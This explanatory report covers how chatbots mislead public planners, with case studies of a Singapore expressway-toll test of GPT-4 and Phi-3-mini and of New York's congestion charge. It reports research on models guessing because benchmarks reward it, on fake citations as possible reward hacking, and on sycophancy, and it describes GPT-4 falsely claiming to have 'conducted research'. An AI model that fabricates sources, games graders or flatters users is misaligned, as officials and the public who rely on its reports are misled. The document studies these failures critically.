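# Language models as advisers to public planners: how generated policy analysis can mislead officials

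## How planners use chatbots, and how a chatbot produces sources and numbers

A language model is a program, trained on large amounts of text, that produces an answer by predicting one piece of text after another. A chatbot is a language model with a conversational interface. Civil servants and their consultants use chatbots to look for evidence, estimate what a policy would do, summarise public responses and draft documents. Some of the resulting work has cited publications that do not exist or included unsupported figures. Such errors are a particular problem for planners, because their decisions often rely on forecasts that nobody can check against events until years later.

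Take a city official who asks a chatbot what a daily charge for driving into the centre would do to traffic, and asks for sources. Within seconds there is a page of clear prose with a percentage and a handful of references. Before the official can rely on it, the page has to be right about several separate things:

- the evidence, meaning what happened in cities that already charge, from studies that exist and that found what the page attributes to them;
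- the baseline, meaning how many vehicles enter this particular centre now, at what hours, and whether the number was already falling;
- the behavioural response, since some drivers will pay, some will take the bus, and others will travel at another hour or go somewhere else;
- the calculation that turns baseline and response into a forecast;
- local law, including whether the city has the power to levy the charge at all.

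The sources and numbers a chatbot gives can be wrong independently of each other. Its accuracy also depends a good deal on how many documents cover a subject. Thousands discuss London's congestion charge, while a smaller city's traffic count may appear in only one council report.

### How many officials use chatbots, and for what

Estimates of AI use among public servants depend heavily on the question asked. In *AI Adoption Rapidly Growing in Public Sector*, an article for the polling company Gallup, Makridis reports that 43% of US public-sector employees used AI at least a few times a year in the last quarter of 2025, and 21% used it daily or several times a week. *Over 70% of Public Servants Worldwide Use AI* (Castro, 2026) reports that over 70% of 3,335 public servants surveyed in ten countries, including the United States, Britain, India and Brazil, used AI, but only 18% thought their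 governments used it effectively. Google sponsored that survey, and it had only about 330 respondents per country, so the Gallup figure is probably the better guide for the United States.

The largest sample comes from Britain, where *People Survey 2025* (Dunton, 2026) reported on 343,961 responses from civil servants at 102 organisations in autumn 2025. Of these respondents, 27% said that AI saved them at least an hour a week. That must understate use, since it leaves out officials who use AI but save less than an hour. At least half of respondents at the Treasury reported the saving, against 22% at the tax authority and at the Department for Work and Pensions. This is roughly the difference we would expect if chatbots help most with writing, because the Treasury mostly writes policy and the other two mostly run services.

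The UK's Department for Business and Trade began a trial of Microsoft 365 Copilot, a chatbot built into office software, in October 2024. Civil Service World's *Copilot* (2025) reports that the evaluation, which covered 1,000 staff, found the largest time savings in written work, while scheduling and generating images took longer than before. The evaluators found no evidence that the saved time made the department more productive. The Joint Research Centre's *GenAI in EU public administrations* (2026) reports that, across 31 interviews, people described using generative AI to draft emails, summarise reports and flag compliance issues.

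These figures describe officials in general. The literature on planners lists possible uses more than it counts actual ones. *Generative AI in Transportation Planning* (Da, Chen and colleagues, 2025) lists demand forecasting, analysis of public opinion and plain summaries of infrastructure plans, and warns that general-purpose models give "hallucinated or unrealistic outputs" in this field. Training has not kept pace with use everywhere. In a New Zealand survey covered by the NZ Herald, 12% of public servants had received any training in using AI at work.

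### How a model writes a reference and a number

*Large Language Models* (Gao, Movaghar and colleagues, 2025), a tutorial for transport readers, explains how a model generates text. Software first splits the text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and represents each one as numbers. In a step called attention, the model updates each token's numbers using a weighted mix of all the others. "Charge" therefore gets different numbers next to "congestion" than next to "battery". Finally, the model assigns every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. The program picks one, usually with some randomness, adds it to the text and repeats the process.

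When the program answering the official's request reaches a point where a source belongs, the probable continuation has the form of a reference: a surname, a year in brackets, a title and a journal. The surnames of transport economists often appear near the words "road pricing" in the training text, so one of them becomes probable, followed by a title of the usual kind. If other authors have cited a study hundreds of times, the correct continuation is much more probable than any other, and the reference comes out right. If the training text contains only a loose pattern, many continuations are about equally probable, and the program still picks one. Because it doesn't look the paper up, it can combine a real author, a plausible title and a real journal into a reference to a paper nobody wrote.

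The model produces numbers in the same way. In its training text, percentages often follow the words "would reduce traffic by", so the model writes a similar figure. It may be close to the truth, because it resembles published results from elsewhere. But it isn't based on a count of this city's traffic, or on any calculation unless the model wrote one out first.

In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, a paper mostly from researchers at OpenAI, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) report asking three chatbots, without web search, for the title of Adam Kalai's doctoral dissertation. The chatbots gave three different titles, and every title and year was wrong. Researchers call a plausible falsehood of this sort a "hallucination".

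Their explanation begins with pretraining, the first stage, in which a model learns to predict text. One might suppose that the falsehoods come from errors in the training text. Kalai and colleagues prove that they would arise even from text without a single error. The proof compares writing a valid statement with a simpler job, sorting statements into valid and erroneous ones. Any language model can serve as a sorter: count a statement as valid if the model gives it a probability above a certain threshold. A model that hardly ever wrote errors would therefore also sort well, and where good sorting is impossible the model must write errors. In symbols:

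error rate ≥ 2 × (sorting error rate) − |V|/|E| − δ

Here |V| is the number of valid statements and |E| the number of plausible but erroneous ones. The last term, δ, measures how far the model's probabilities are from the frequencies in the training text, and pretraining tends to make it small. A birthday has 364 wrong dates for each right one, so |V|/|E| is also tiny, and the result depends mainly on the sorting error.

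A model cannot reliably sort true statements from false ones when the facts follow no pattern, as with birthdays but not spelling. Kalai and colleagues show that for such arbitrary facts, the error rate after pretraining should be at least about the share of facts that appear exactly once in the training text. If 20% of birthdays appear once, the model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. Models rarely get a country's capital wrong, because it appears so often. A later paper, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026), gives town meeting notes as another source of one-off facts. Baseline traffic counts and local bylaws are facts of this kind, so a chatbot working from training alone is likely to be weakest on them.

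References fit the theory less well. Authors publicise their work, so the same title turns up on web pages, in CVs and in other people's bibliographies, and invented references should be rare if the counting argument were the whole explanation. Kalai and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest that a neural network may store titles less reliably than a database built from the same text. That seems plausible, but they do not measure it.

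### Why training can reward a guess

After pretraining, developers train models further to remove such errors, and this removes many of them. Kalai and colleagues argue that the tests developers use to choose between models undermine this training by rewarding guesses. Most tests give one point for a right answer and none for a wrong answer or "I don't know", so a guess with any chance of being right scores higher on average than admitting ignorance. Of ten widely used tests they examined, only one gave any credit for expressing uncertainty. On a test of short factual questions, OpenAI's o4-mini scored slightly higher for accuracy than GPT-5-mini, even though it got more than three quarters of the questions wrong. GPT-5-mini often declined to answer and made far fewer errors.

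Their remedy is to state the scoring rule in the question. If "I don't know" earns t points, answering raises the expected score only when the chance p of being right is greater than t. A penalty of t/(1 − t) for each wrong answer, or three points when t is 0.75, sets the same threshold. They tested this on four leading models of late 2025, which declined more often as t rose. But at 0.75 and 0.9, all four scored worse than a model that declined every question.

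Moon (2026), in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, tested this more closely on small open models. With t at 0.75, adding a line that limited the reply to an answer or "I abstain" raised the share of questions the models declined from 20% to 91%. Within that format, raising the stated stakes by moving t from 0.5 to 0.9 changed the share by less than one percentage point. According to Kalai and colleagues' evidence, larger models respond better to the stakes, but an official who adds "only answer if you are 90% sure" should not treat the answers the model gives as 90% reliable.

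Asking for sources can also make false citations more common. Naboulsi (2026), in *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?*, put 900 questions to open models at several stages of training. In models past the pretraining stage, a request for at least two academic citations raised the share of answers with a false citation from 34% to 74%. A request for an equally long answer that did not mention sources had a clearly smaller effect, so length does not explain the rise. Naboulsi hypothesized that further training teaches models to look well sourced because nobody checks the sources. A simple program that scored only the surface features of the citations gave higher scores to the further-trained models' output, largely because it contained more citations. But Naboulsi concludes that the hypothesis remains unproven, since a model that merely follows the instruction to cite would behave in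 the same way. The official made the same kind of request by typing "give sources", but the experiment included no closed commercial models.

Human judgement may add to the problem. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale (2025)* notes that the people who rate answers during training often prefer confident, fluent answers to hedged ones, so a plausible invention can be rated above an admission of ignorance. *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS) (2026)* describes a proof by Xu and others that every language model will hallucinate on some inputs. Kalai and colleagues reply that a system would never hallucinate if it answered only from a question-and-answer database and a calculator, and otherwise output "I don't know". Much of this dispute depends on whether "I don't know" counts as an error. For a planner it does not, because an official who gets no figure can ask a traffic engineer.

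### What retrieval and code execution change

Retrieval means letting the model search documents and answer from what it finds, rather than from training alone. It helps most with citing sources that exist, because the model can copy a reference from a document it has found. But the model still writes the sentence describing what the document found, and that sentence can be wrong. Naboulsi cites error rates of 17% to 33% for commercial legal research tools that search a database of cases before they answer. Retrieval also cannot supply what no document contains. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* notes that some questions have no available answer, however well a model searches. The effect of a charge that the city has not yet introduced is one such question. The official can find evidence about other cities, but somebody still has to forecast the effect in this one.

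With code execution, the model writes a short program and a computer runs it, so the arithmetic is exact. More importantly, the program leaves a record, so another analyst can read the inputs, change one and run it again. But running the program doesn't check whether the inputs are right. If the model took the drivers' response to a charge from a vague pattern in its training text, the program will multiply it by the traffic count correctly, but the result will be no more reliable than that guess.

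### Four ways the answer can fail

The official's page can go wrong in four ways that call for different checks.

A fabricated citation is a reference to a work that does not exist. It is the most embarrassing failure and the easiest to catch, because a search of a library catalogue or the journal's website usually shows whether the work exists.

A misattributed citation points to a real work that does not support the claim, or gives it the wrong authors, title or link. The title turns up in a search and the link may open, so the error survives a quick check and someone has to read the study to catch it. Researchers differ on where misattribution ends and fabrication begins. Naboulsi counts a real title with another work's authors as fabricated, so rates from different studies may not be comparable.

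An unsupported estimate is a figure given without data, a method or a source that would let anyone reproduce it. A reader can test an estimate by asking for the inputs and trying to recalculate the number. A correct guess would fail this test, so an unsupported estimate is not necessarily false.

A chatbot can also leave out evidence that points the other way, such as studies in which traffic crept back after a few years, even when every sentence it writes is true and every reference is sound. The official may have invited this by asking how much the charge would *cut* traffic. *A practical risk framework for large language model use* describes how training on human feedback induces sycophancy, a systematic tendency to agree with the user. Omissions are probably the hardest failure to find, because there is nothing on the page to look up, so the reader has to know the literature already or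 search it separately.

### What a forecast that someone can check contains

Price elasticity is the percentage change in demand for each one per cent change in price:

ε = (ΔQ / Q) ÷ (ΔP / P)

Q is the number of trips, P the price, and Δ the change in each. An elasticity of −0.3 means that a price rise of one per cent cuts trips by 0.3%. A new congestion charge causes an immediate difficulty, because the old price was zero and no percentage change from zero exists. Transport analysts get round it with generalised cost, the full cost of a trip to the traveller with time converted to money:

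G = M + v × T

M is the money spent on tolls, fuel and parking, T is the travel time, and v is what an hour is worth to the traveller. An analyst can work out the percentage by which the charge raises G, then use an elasticity with respect to G to calculate the change in trips.

An elasticity therefore means little unless the reader knows which price it refers to. If travel time stays the same, the elasticity with respect to the toll equals the elasticity with respect to G, the cost of the trip, multiplied by the toll's share of G. If the toll is a fifth of G, the toll elasticity is only a fifth of the elasticity with respect to G. A chatbot can easily write a fluent paragraph that takes an elasticity from a study of one price and applies it to the other.

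Travel time also changes. When some drivers leave the road, T falls for the rest, and the quicker trip draws a few drivers back. Predicting this feedback across a whole city requires a travel demand model, which estimates how many trips people make, where they go, and which mode and route they use. *Exploring the Roles of Large Language Models in Reshaping Transportation Systems* (Nie, Sun and Ma, 2025) describes such models as a virtual testbed for scenarios. Some represent a traveller's choice among a few options, and others simulate each person's activities. Analysts calibrate the model by adjusting it until it reproduces observed traffic counts. They then run it with and without the charge, and the difference between the two results is the forecast.

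The forecast may still be badly wrong, perhaps because the analysts misjudged the value of time or assumed a bus service that never arrived, but their assumptions are on file. After the charge begins, another team can compare the forecast with new counts, put the actual bus timetable into the model and see how much of the error disappears. The percentage in the chatbot's paragraph has no assumptions or inputs that a team could replace in this way. The official can ask the chatbot where the percentage came from, but the reply is also generated text, and Da and colleagues caution that language models "can generate plausible but misleading explanations".

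## Singapore: two models advise on changing an expressway toll

Singapore first charged drivers for using congested roads in 1975 and regularly revises the tolls, so its planners routinely predict how a new toll will affect traffic. In *Beyond Words*, Ying, Li and Yu (2024) tested how well two language models could guide a planner through this work. The test used the Kallang–Paya Lebar Expressway, which commuters take from the north-east of the island to the commercial and industrial districts in the south. The planner wants to know how a different price at one gantry, an overhead frame that charges passing cars, would change the volume and speed of traffic.

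The models were OpenAI's GPT-4 and Microsoft's Phi-3-mini, which is small enough to run on a phone. Far more capable models have since replaced both, so their scores are a poor guide to what a planner would get today. Their mistakes are more instructive than the scores, because the preprint quotes many of their answers at length and anyone can check them.

Researchers had already asked a chatbot much more general questions about transport. For *How does ChatGPT Introduce Transport Problems and Solutions in North America?*, Kim and Lee (2023) asked ChatGPT in early 2023 what the important transport issues were in the United States and in Canada, and what would solve them. They asked each of the four questions five times. They compared the answers with their own knowledge of the field, found them broadly sensible, and left a fuller check of the facts to later work. The word "congestion" came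 up more often in the answers about Canada, although traffic is typically worse in American cities. A toll forecast should be a better test than advice to invest in public transport, which is hard to get wrong, because the forecast's error can be measured.

### The exams before the toll

Ying and colleagues tested the models at three levels: general skill with maps and data, knowledge of transport tools, and the toll problem itself. These are the results for the two lower levels:

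| Level | Test | GPT-4 | Phi-3-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maps and data | Mapping exam | 52 of 60 | 42 of 60 |
| Maps and data | Questions about a table of traffic data | 89% | 53% |
| Transport tools | Transit data format, 195 questions | 66% | 43% |
| Transport tools | Simulation software, 120 questions | 81% | 72% |

The transit data format is the General Transit Feed Specification, in which bus and rail operators publish their timetables. The simulation software is MATSim, which models the journeys of individual travellers over a day. ChatGPT drafted the questions about MATSim and the researchers edited them. Using ChatGPT to draft the questions might have favoured GPT-4, though GPT-4's lead was smaller on the MATSim exam than on any other.

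The questions about the traffic table are probably more useful than those about data formats, because the model has to work out an answer that a planner couldn't just look up. The table listed 40,000 stretches of road in Singapore, with the length of each and the simulated traffic and travel time for every hour. One question asked for the average speed on each stretch. GPT-4 correctly divided the length by the travel time and converted the result to kilometres per hour. Phi-3-mini divided a number of vehicles by a distance. That formula gives a higher speed when a road carries more cars, so a planner using it to look for congestion would wrongly identify the emptiest roads as the most congested.

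### Two ways to forecast the effect of a toll

For the toll problem, the researchers chose two methods that a human planner might use and asked the models for help with each step.

The elasticity method starts from records of past toll changes. The planner checks the data, works out the price elasticity of traffic at the gantry, compares it with published values, applies it to the proposed toll and writes a recommendation. The simulation method, known as agent-based modelling, starts from individual trips. The planner picks out the trips that pass the gantry, calculates the generalised cost of each, looks for the cost at which drivers would choose another road, and then simulates different tolls.

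Two transport experts graded the answers from 0 to 4 on how well the model understood the request, interpreted the data and made recommendations. For the simulation method, they also graded how well the answer would help produce a report. In the published comparisons, they preferred GPT-4 on every question except how to estimate the elasticity, where they slightly preferred Phi-3-mini because it gave a formula and more statistical techniques.

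### The published elasticities

In the elasticity method, the main safeguard against a calculation error is to compare the result with published values. Ying and colleagues therefore asked both models to gather elasticities from published studies.

Phi-3-mini named two articles about Singapore but gave no elasticity from either. Partway through the date of a third reference, its answer turned into an essay on how writers appeal to emotion, with examples from *Romeo and Juliet*, *War and Peace* and other classics. The essay describes Lady Capulet grieving for a dead son, but in the play she has a daughter.

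GPT-4's answer looked far better. It began "After conducting research", though the model could not search the literature during the test. It listed four works, with an elasticity or a range for each. All four works exist, but the figures are much less reliable.

The clearest mismatch concerns London, which introduced a £5 daily charge in 2003. GPT-4 gave the correct journal, volume and pages for Santos and Shaffer (2004), in *Preliminary Results of the London Congestion Charging Scheme*, and attributed to them a price elasticity of −0.17. Their own estimates run from −1.32 to −2.10, and they are elasticities with respect to generalised cost. By their reckoning, an average day's driving had cost £13.82 in time and running costs. The charge added £5, but quicker journeys saved £1.40 and more reliable ones £0.35, so the net increase was £3.25, or 23.5%. The number of cars entering the zone fell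 by 31%:

ε = −31% ÷ 23.5% ≈ −1.32

Including fixed costs such as insurance makes the same £3.25 a smaller percentage increase, which gives the estimate of −2.10. Santos and Shaffer caution that an economic slowdown may have caused part of the fall in traffic. Even so, a planner who applied −0.17 to the 23.5% increase would predict a fall of only 4%.

GPT-4 did no better on the article closest to the planner's problem. It attributed elasticities of −0.14 for cars and −0.24 for taxis to Olszewski and Xie (2005), in *Modelling the effects of road pricing on traffic in Singapore*, but according to their abstract, cars respond more to the toll than other vehicles do. They also found a stronger response on expressways than at the edge of the city centre, and a weaker one in the morning peak than in the afternoon. GPT-4 left out both of these findings, which a planner would want to know when setting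 an expressway toll.

The list also included *Congestion charging and car use* (Li and Hensher, 2012), with the right title but the wrong year, volume and pages. GPT-4 cited this review for a short-run elasticity between −0.15 and −0.45 and a long-run elasticity between −0.22 and −0.9. The review's abstract describes 20 studies of how people respond to congestion charges and whether they accept them, but gives no elasticities. GPT-4 cited the remaining entry, a textbook by Small and Verhoef, for a range of −0.1 to −0.3 but gave no page number, so a planner would have to search the whole book to confirm the range.

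So GPT-4's list contained misattributed citations rather than fabricated ones. The experts preferred it to Phi-3-mini's because it "provides a concise list of relevant studies". The preprint describes no attempt to look up the studies, and the grading criteria did not require one. The experts probably did not check, since the abstract of the London article alone would have shown them the mismatch.

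This matters more than it would in a literature review, because the planner uses the list to decide whether to trust a calculation. GPT-4's figures may be roughly right for Singapore. Santos and Shaffer cite earlier studies of the city that found elasticities between −0.12 and −0.35 with respect to the toll, and most of GPT-4's figures fall in that range. But numbers that only resemble the literature will appear to confirm any ordinary result, including a mistaken one. They can also make a correct result look wrong. A planner who repeated the London calculation and got −1.32 would find −0.17 for the same scheme in GPT-4's list, and might waste a day looking for a nonexistent error.

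The planner then has to turn the elasticity into a traffic forecast, and here GPT-4 made a mistake with a minus sign. It correctly told the planner to multiply the elasticity by the percentage change in the toll. Then it gave this formula:

new volume = current volume × (1 − percentage change in traffic)

Suppose 1,000 cars an hour pass the gantry, the toll rises by 25% and the elasticity is −0.14, a value from GPT-4's list. Traffic should change by −3.5%, to 965 cars an hour. But GPT-4's formula subtracts the change, and subtracting a negative number gives 1,035, as if the higher toll attracted cars. The formula works only if the planner first drops the minus sign from the elasticity, which GPT-4 did not mention. A planner would probably notice traffic rising with the toll, but could miss it in a spreadsheet covering dozens of gantries and hours. The experts' published comparison of answers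 on the elasticity method does not cover this question.

### The scripts for simulated trips

For the simulation method, the researchers described a MATSim dataset of 9,668 simulated travellers and asked for scripts in R, a programming language for statistics. The dataset recorded each trip's start time, duration and route, and the names of the districts where it began and ended.

When asked to chart traffic over the day, Phi-3-mini wrote a script that first selected trips whose starting and finishing districts were both "ZONE_G50". The model had made up this code and labelled it an assumption in a comment. The real entries are names such as "Punggol Field", so the script would select no trips. Even with a valid code, it would keep only trips that began and ended beside the gantry and leave out the commuters who drive past it.

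Another request exposed a problem in the test itself. The researchers described a data column that marked trips through Gantry 60, but they asked for the trips through Gantry 50, probably by mistake. Neither model mentioned the discrepancy, though a human assistant would probably have asked which gantry they meant, because the column would have made the job trivial if they meant Gantry 60.

Phi-3-mini invented coordinates for the gantry, with a negative latitude that puts it south of the equator, though Singapore is north of it. Its script then kept a trip only if the coordinates of its start and end exactly equalled one of the gantry's two numbers. The dataset's coordinates are six-digit numbers such as 378514, so again no trip could qualify. GPT-4 sensibly asked the planner for the gantry's location, but it described each trip by its start and end points and ignored the recorded route,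 so a trip that passed under the gantry halfway would not count. The experts nevertheless wrote that both models had provided "accurate scripts" for this task. The appendix prints one set of answers and the experts may have seen others, but running either of these scripts on the data would have exposed the problem.

GPT-4 did better on the definition of generalised cost, giving the standard formula with a separate cost for distance. But when it applied the definition to the whole dataset, it read the hours from the first two characters of each travel time. The dataset writes the hour with one digit (twelve minutes and forty seconds is "0:12:40"), so every travel time would come out as missing, which is inconvenient but hard to overlook.

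The script for testing higher tolls contains a much less visible error. For a toll increase of 20%, GPT-4 multiplied the *entire* cost of each trip by 1.2, including the time and the distance, and then assigned each driver to the cheapest route. An example with the placeholder prices from GPT-4's earlier script (10 cents a minute, 15 cents a kilometre and a $2 toll) shows the effect. Suppose a driver can take the expressway, which is 15 kilometres and 20 minutes, or a free road, which is 20 kilometres and 35 minutes:

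| | Expressway | Free road | Cheaper route |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the increase | $6.25 | $6.50 | Expressway |
| Toll 20% higher, calculated correctly | $6.65 | $6.50 | Free road |
| Toll 20% higher, by GPT-4's script | $7.50 | $7.80 | Expressway |

The 40-cent toll increase is enough to make this driver switch to the free road. GPT-4's version raises the cost of both routes by 20%, so the cheaper route stays cheaper. This is true for every driver and every percentage, so the script can never predict that anyone will change route. A planner could easily mistake this for a finding that drivers barely respond to the toll, and recommend a large increase.

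GPT-4 added five limitations to the script. One was that it assumed a uniform percentage increase across all routes. This is close to the fault, but GPT-4 did not state the consequence. The experts praised the answer for its "excellent understanding of user intent" and insightful interpretation of the data.

Elsewhere GPT-4 had recommended a sound method, rerunning the whole traffic simulation for each toll and counting the trips that still passed the gantry. Ying and colleagues mention TrafficGPT, an assistant that runs traffic software itself, but in their own test the planner would have had to run the simulation.

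### What the grades measured

The experts mainly judged which of the two answers was better, and an answer can be the better of two without being good enough to use. For example, GPT-4's list of studies was certainly more useful than an essay on Shakespeare. No human planner did the same work for comparison, so the grades also don't show whether a model would do better or worse than a junior colleague with access to a library.

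Nobody compared a toll's predicted effect with its observed effect, which is a more serious gap. Singapore is an unusually good place to do this. Xie and Olszewski (2011) explain in *Modelling the effects of road pricing on traffic using ERP traffic data* that the authorities revised the charges every three months and that the charging system recorded the traffic. They used these records to forecast drivers' short-term response to a change of rate. Researchers could give a language model the records from before one revision, ask it to predict the traffic afterwards, and compare its prediction with the gantry's count and with a conventional forecast. Phi-3-mini recommended much the same comparison to the planner, as the last step of its advice on using elasticities.

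The journal *Geo-Spatial Information Science* published the study online in April 2025 as *Beyond words*, by Ying, Li and Yu. The abstract of this version reports that GPT-4 was 91% accurate in "real-world transport decision support". In the preprint, that part of the test had no correct answers to check against, so experts graded the responses. The figure is therefore best read as a high grade for answers that looked useful, not as evidence that nine out of ten toll forecasts would be right.

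The preprint also contains two errors about the models. It puts GPT-4 at 170 trillion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) without citing a source, although OpenAI did not disclose the size when it released GPT-4. It also credits Phi-3-mini to Anthropic in collaboration with Microsoft, but Microsoft developed it. Neither error affects the scores or appears in the abstract of the 2025 version. Still, a planner might be less inclined to question an unsupported figure when it appears in a research paper.

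A test with worked solutions measures accuracy more reliably. In *Benchmarking the Capabilities of Large Language Models in Transportation System Engineering*, Syed, Light and colleagues (2024) gave seven models 140 problems from undergraduate courses, and human experts marked the answers. GPT-4 solved 55% of them, and the best model, Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, solved 67%. None of the seven solved more than two of the five problems in transport economics, though five problems are too few to show that the models are particularly weak in that subject. These models are also out of date, and newer ones would probably score much higher on such coursework.

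Syed and colleagues also asked the models to double-check their solutions. GPT-4 and its successor GPT-4o gave the most consistent answers, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which had scored highest, was among the less consistent. Consistency offers little reassurance, because a model can repeat a wrong answer.

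## New York: checking a generated estimate of a congestion charge's effects

New York began charging vehicles to enter Manhattan south of 60th Street on 5 January 2025. The peak charge for a car with an electronic tag is $9 a day. Planners published a forecast beforehand, and cameras have counted the traffic since, so an official can compare a prediction with the outcome, which nobody did in the Singapore test.

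More officials will soon want such predictions. *Trump said congestion pricing would end NYC* (Nessen, 2026) reports that the federal government, which tried to stop New York's charge and lost in court, now offers $100 million to cities of more than a million people for traffic measures, including congestion charges. Suppose an official in one of these cities asks a chatbot what to expect from a congestion charge, and the chatbot answers that New York's charge cut traffic by 15%.

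### Where the 15% comes from

The figure is real, but it is a forecast from the environmental assessment that federal law required before the charge could start. According to *Roadway Pricing* (2025), a review by the Boston Region MPO, the area's planning body, the assessment predicted 15% fewer vehicles a day, 5% fewer miles driven and more than $1 billion a year in revenue. Planners made these predictions with a travel demand model that simulates people's daily activities. They looked first at the city and four nearby New Jersey counties, then at a wider region including Long Island and part of Connecticut.

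The official also needs to know which toll a forecast was for. Vital City's *Congestion Pricing, One Year In* recounts that Governor Kathy Hochul cut the planned $15 toll by 40% when she postponed the start. The assessment came before that cut, so any gap between its forecast and the results is partly due to the lower toll, not only to forecasting error.

The predictions of conventional models can also differ greatly from each other and from what happens. *Comparing Congestion Pricing Strategies with Evidence from a Large-Scale Simulation Framework* (Mori, de Souza and colleagues, 2024) gives an example of each. A simulation of New York's proposed tolls predicted more than twice the reduction in car trips that the Regional Plan Association, a research group, had predicted. A toll tunnel in Sydney attracted about 30,000 vehicles a day, when its planners had expected 90,000.

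### Fewer vehicles, but by how much?

The Metropolitan Transportation Authority (MTA), which runs the subway and collects the charge, had to estimate how many vehicles would have entered the zone without a toll. The MTA's *Congestion Relief Zone Tolling First Evaluation Report* (2026) starts from counts on a typical October weekday in 2022 and 2023, when about 640,000 vehicles entered. The MTA used bridge and tunnel traffic to adjust this figure for the other months, then adjusted it again for weekends. From January to October 2025, average daily entries were 11% below this baseline. The gap ranged from 8% in January to 14% in June and August.

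The chatbot's 15% should have been 11%, but the official also needs to know what area the 11% covers. The old counts didn't separate the streets from two riverside highways that drivers can use without paying, so the baseline includes those highways. The MTA's *ICYMI* (2026), a press release for the first anniversary, describes the reduction as 27 million fewer vehicles entering the tolled zone, which doesn't include the highways. A chatbot that repeated this description would repeat the MTA's mistake.

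The 11% also combines vehicles that pay very different amounts. Taxi passengers pay 75 cents a trip and Uber and Lyft passengers pay $1.50, instead of the $9 toll. According to the MTA, cars, pickups and vans made up 65.7% of weekday entries before the toll and 59.8% afterwards. Applying these shares to the 640,000 baseline and the 2025 weekday average of about 573,000 suggests that private vehicles fell by roughly 18%, while taxis and ride-hail cars rose by about 10%. The 18% is probably somewhat too high, since the older counts may have missed some ride-hail cars. Even so, an official in a city with few taxis who copies the 11% could seriously underestimate how much a charge would reduce traffic.

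Entries fell again in 2026, although the toll stayed the same. SparkyData's *Twenty months of the toll* (2026), an analysis of the MTA's public data, found that weekday entries between March and mid-September were 3.4% lower than a year earlier. Entries by cars, pickups and vans fell by 7%, while entries by the taxi class rose by 2%. One possible cause is the price of petrol, which had risen by nearly 19%, according to the minutes in the MTA's *Bridges & Tunnels Committee Meeting* (2026). January's entries were 10% lower than a year before, partly because of a snowstorm (MTA, 2026). A chatbot asked in February might have presented January's fall as the toll's growing effect.

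The committee papers put average daily entries to the tolled zone in the first half of 2026 at 478,218, down 1.0% on 2025. This seems to conflict with SparkyData's 3.4%. The two figures cover different days and months, but the papers' average may also be based on the wrong number of days. Dividing their total of 84,644,565 entries by 478,218 gives 177 days, the number from 5 January to 30 June. That is the right number for 2025, but the first half of 2026 had 181 days. If the 2026 total covers all 181, the daily average was about 467,600 and the fall was about 3%. If the total leaves out the first four days of January, the 1.0% is correct. An official would have to ask the MTA which days the total covers.

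### Miles and money

The MTA estimates that vehicles drove 7.1% fewer miles in the zone from January to September 2025 than a year earlier. The assessment's forecast of 5% covered a larger area, including the free highways and the bridges and tunnels into the zone. For that area the measured fall was 5.8%, so this is the figure to compare:

| | Forecast | Measured in 2025, with a $9 toll |
|---|---|---|
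| Vehicles entering | −15% | −11% |
| Miles driven, larger area | −5% | −5.8% |
| Revenue in a year | over $1 billion | $578 million |

The revenue figure comes from slides by Adam Schmidt of the Citizens Budget Commission, a watchdog on public spending, for the Transportation Research Board's *New York City Congestion Pricing* (2026). It appears to be net of expenses, because the MTA had reported $518 million net by the end of November. "Revenue" in a generated answer could mean the amount before or after expenses, so it is worth checking which. According to the MTA, the toll brought in $363.2 million in the first half of 2026, and $308.9 million remained after expenses, about 15% less.

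Officials can also use New York's total as a quick check on estimates for other cities. Chicago Policy Review's *The Second City* (2025) quotes an estimate that congestion pricing in Chicago could raise between $756 million and $1.3 billion a year. Even the lower figure is well above what New York raised from one of the busiest business districts in the world. The estimate may assume a higher toll or cover more roads, but an official who got it from a chatbot should check whether it does before putting it in a budget.

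### Speeds went up, or down, or hardly changed

A chatbot could truthfully give almost any answer about speed:

| What was measured | Result | Reported by |
|---|---|---|
| Morning speeds on eight bridges and tunnels into the zone | +23% | MTA |
| Weekday speeds in the zone and on its free highways, peak toll hours | +4.0% | MTA |
| Taxi and ride-hail trips within the business district | +1% | Transportation Research Board |
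| The city's yellow-taxi speed indicator | down to 6.5 mph, the lowest in the city's open records | SparkyData |
| Speed in the zone compared with an estimate of speed without the toll | about +11% | SparkyData, citing a working paper that used Google Maps |

The first two results differ mainly because a bridge has no pedestrians crossing the road and no double-parked vans, so a drop in traffic makes more difference there. The analysts got the 23% by averaging the eight percentage changes, which gives extra weight to the Holland Tunnel, where speeds rose 51% from a very low start. The average speed itself rose 21%, from 15.4 to 18.6 mph.

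The last result measures something different from the others. Traffic might have slowed in 2025 without the toll, in which case a small rise in speed, or even none, would be compatible with a large benefit. Summaries can easily omit this distinction. Kessler (2026), in *A Congestion Pricing Victory Lap*, a newsletter from a group that supports the charge, says only that speed "is up" by 11%. A model trained on text like this would learn the figure without the distinction.

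METRO Magazine cites a report by the Regional Plan Association and the navigation company Waze, which found that delays in the zone fell by 25%. Delay is only the extra time congestion adds to a trip, so it changes by a larger percentage than speed does. For example, if a mile takes 7.5 minutes in traffic and would take 5 on an empty street, the delay is 2.5 minutes. Driving 4% faster saves about 0.3 minutes, which is nearly 12% of the delay.

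### From $9 to $12

The car toll is due to rise to $12 in 2028. An official who wants to know whether a generated forecast of the effect is plausible can do the sum by hand. Suppose that 100,000 vehicles a day pay the toll, and that the price elasticity is constant:

entries after = entries before × (12 ÷ 9)^ε

The formula in effect raises the toll in many tiny steps and applies the elasticity ε to each. With an elasticity of −0.3, it gives a fall of 8.3% for the 33% rise. Simply multiplying the elasticity by the rise would give 10%, but that method works well only for small changes.

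| Elasticity | Entries after | Change in entries | Change in revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.1 | 97,200 | −2.8% | +29.6% |
| −0.3 | 91,700 | −8.3% | +22.3% |
| −0.5 | 86,600 | −13.4% | +15.5% |

These inputs are illustrative, not taken from New York's traffic. Published values for tolls include the −0.12 to −0.35 in the Singapore studies that Santos and Shaffer cite. At −0.12, entries in this example would fall by 3.4% and revenue would rise by 28.8%; at −0.35, entries would fall by 9.6% and revenue would rise by 20.6%. New York's drivers could respond more or less strongly than Singapore's, so the range is only a rough guide.

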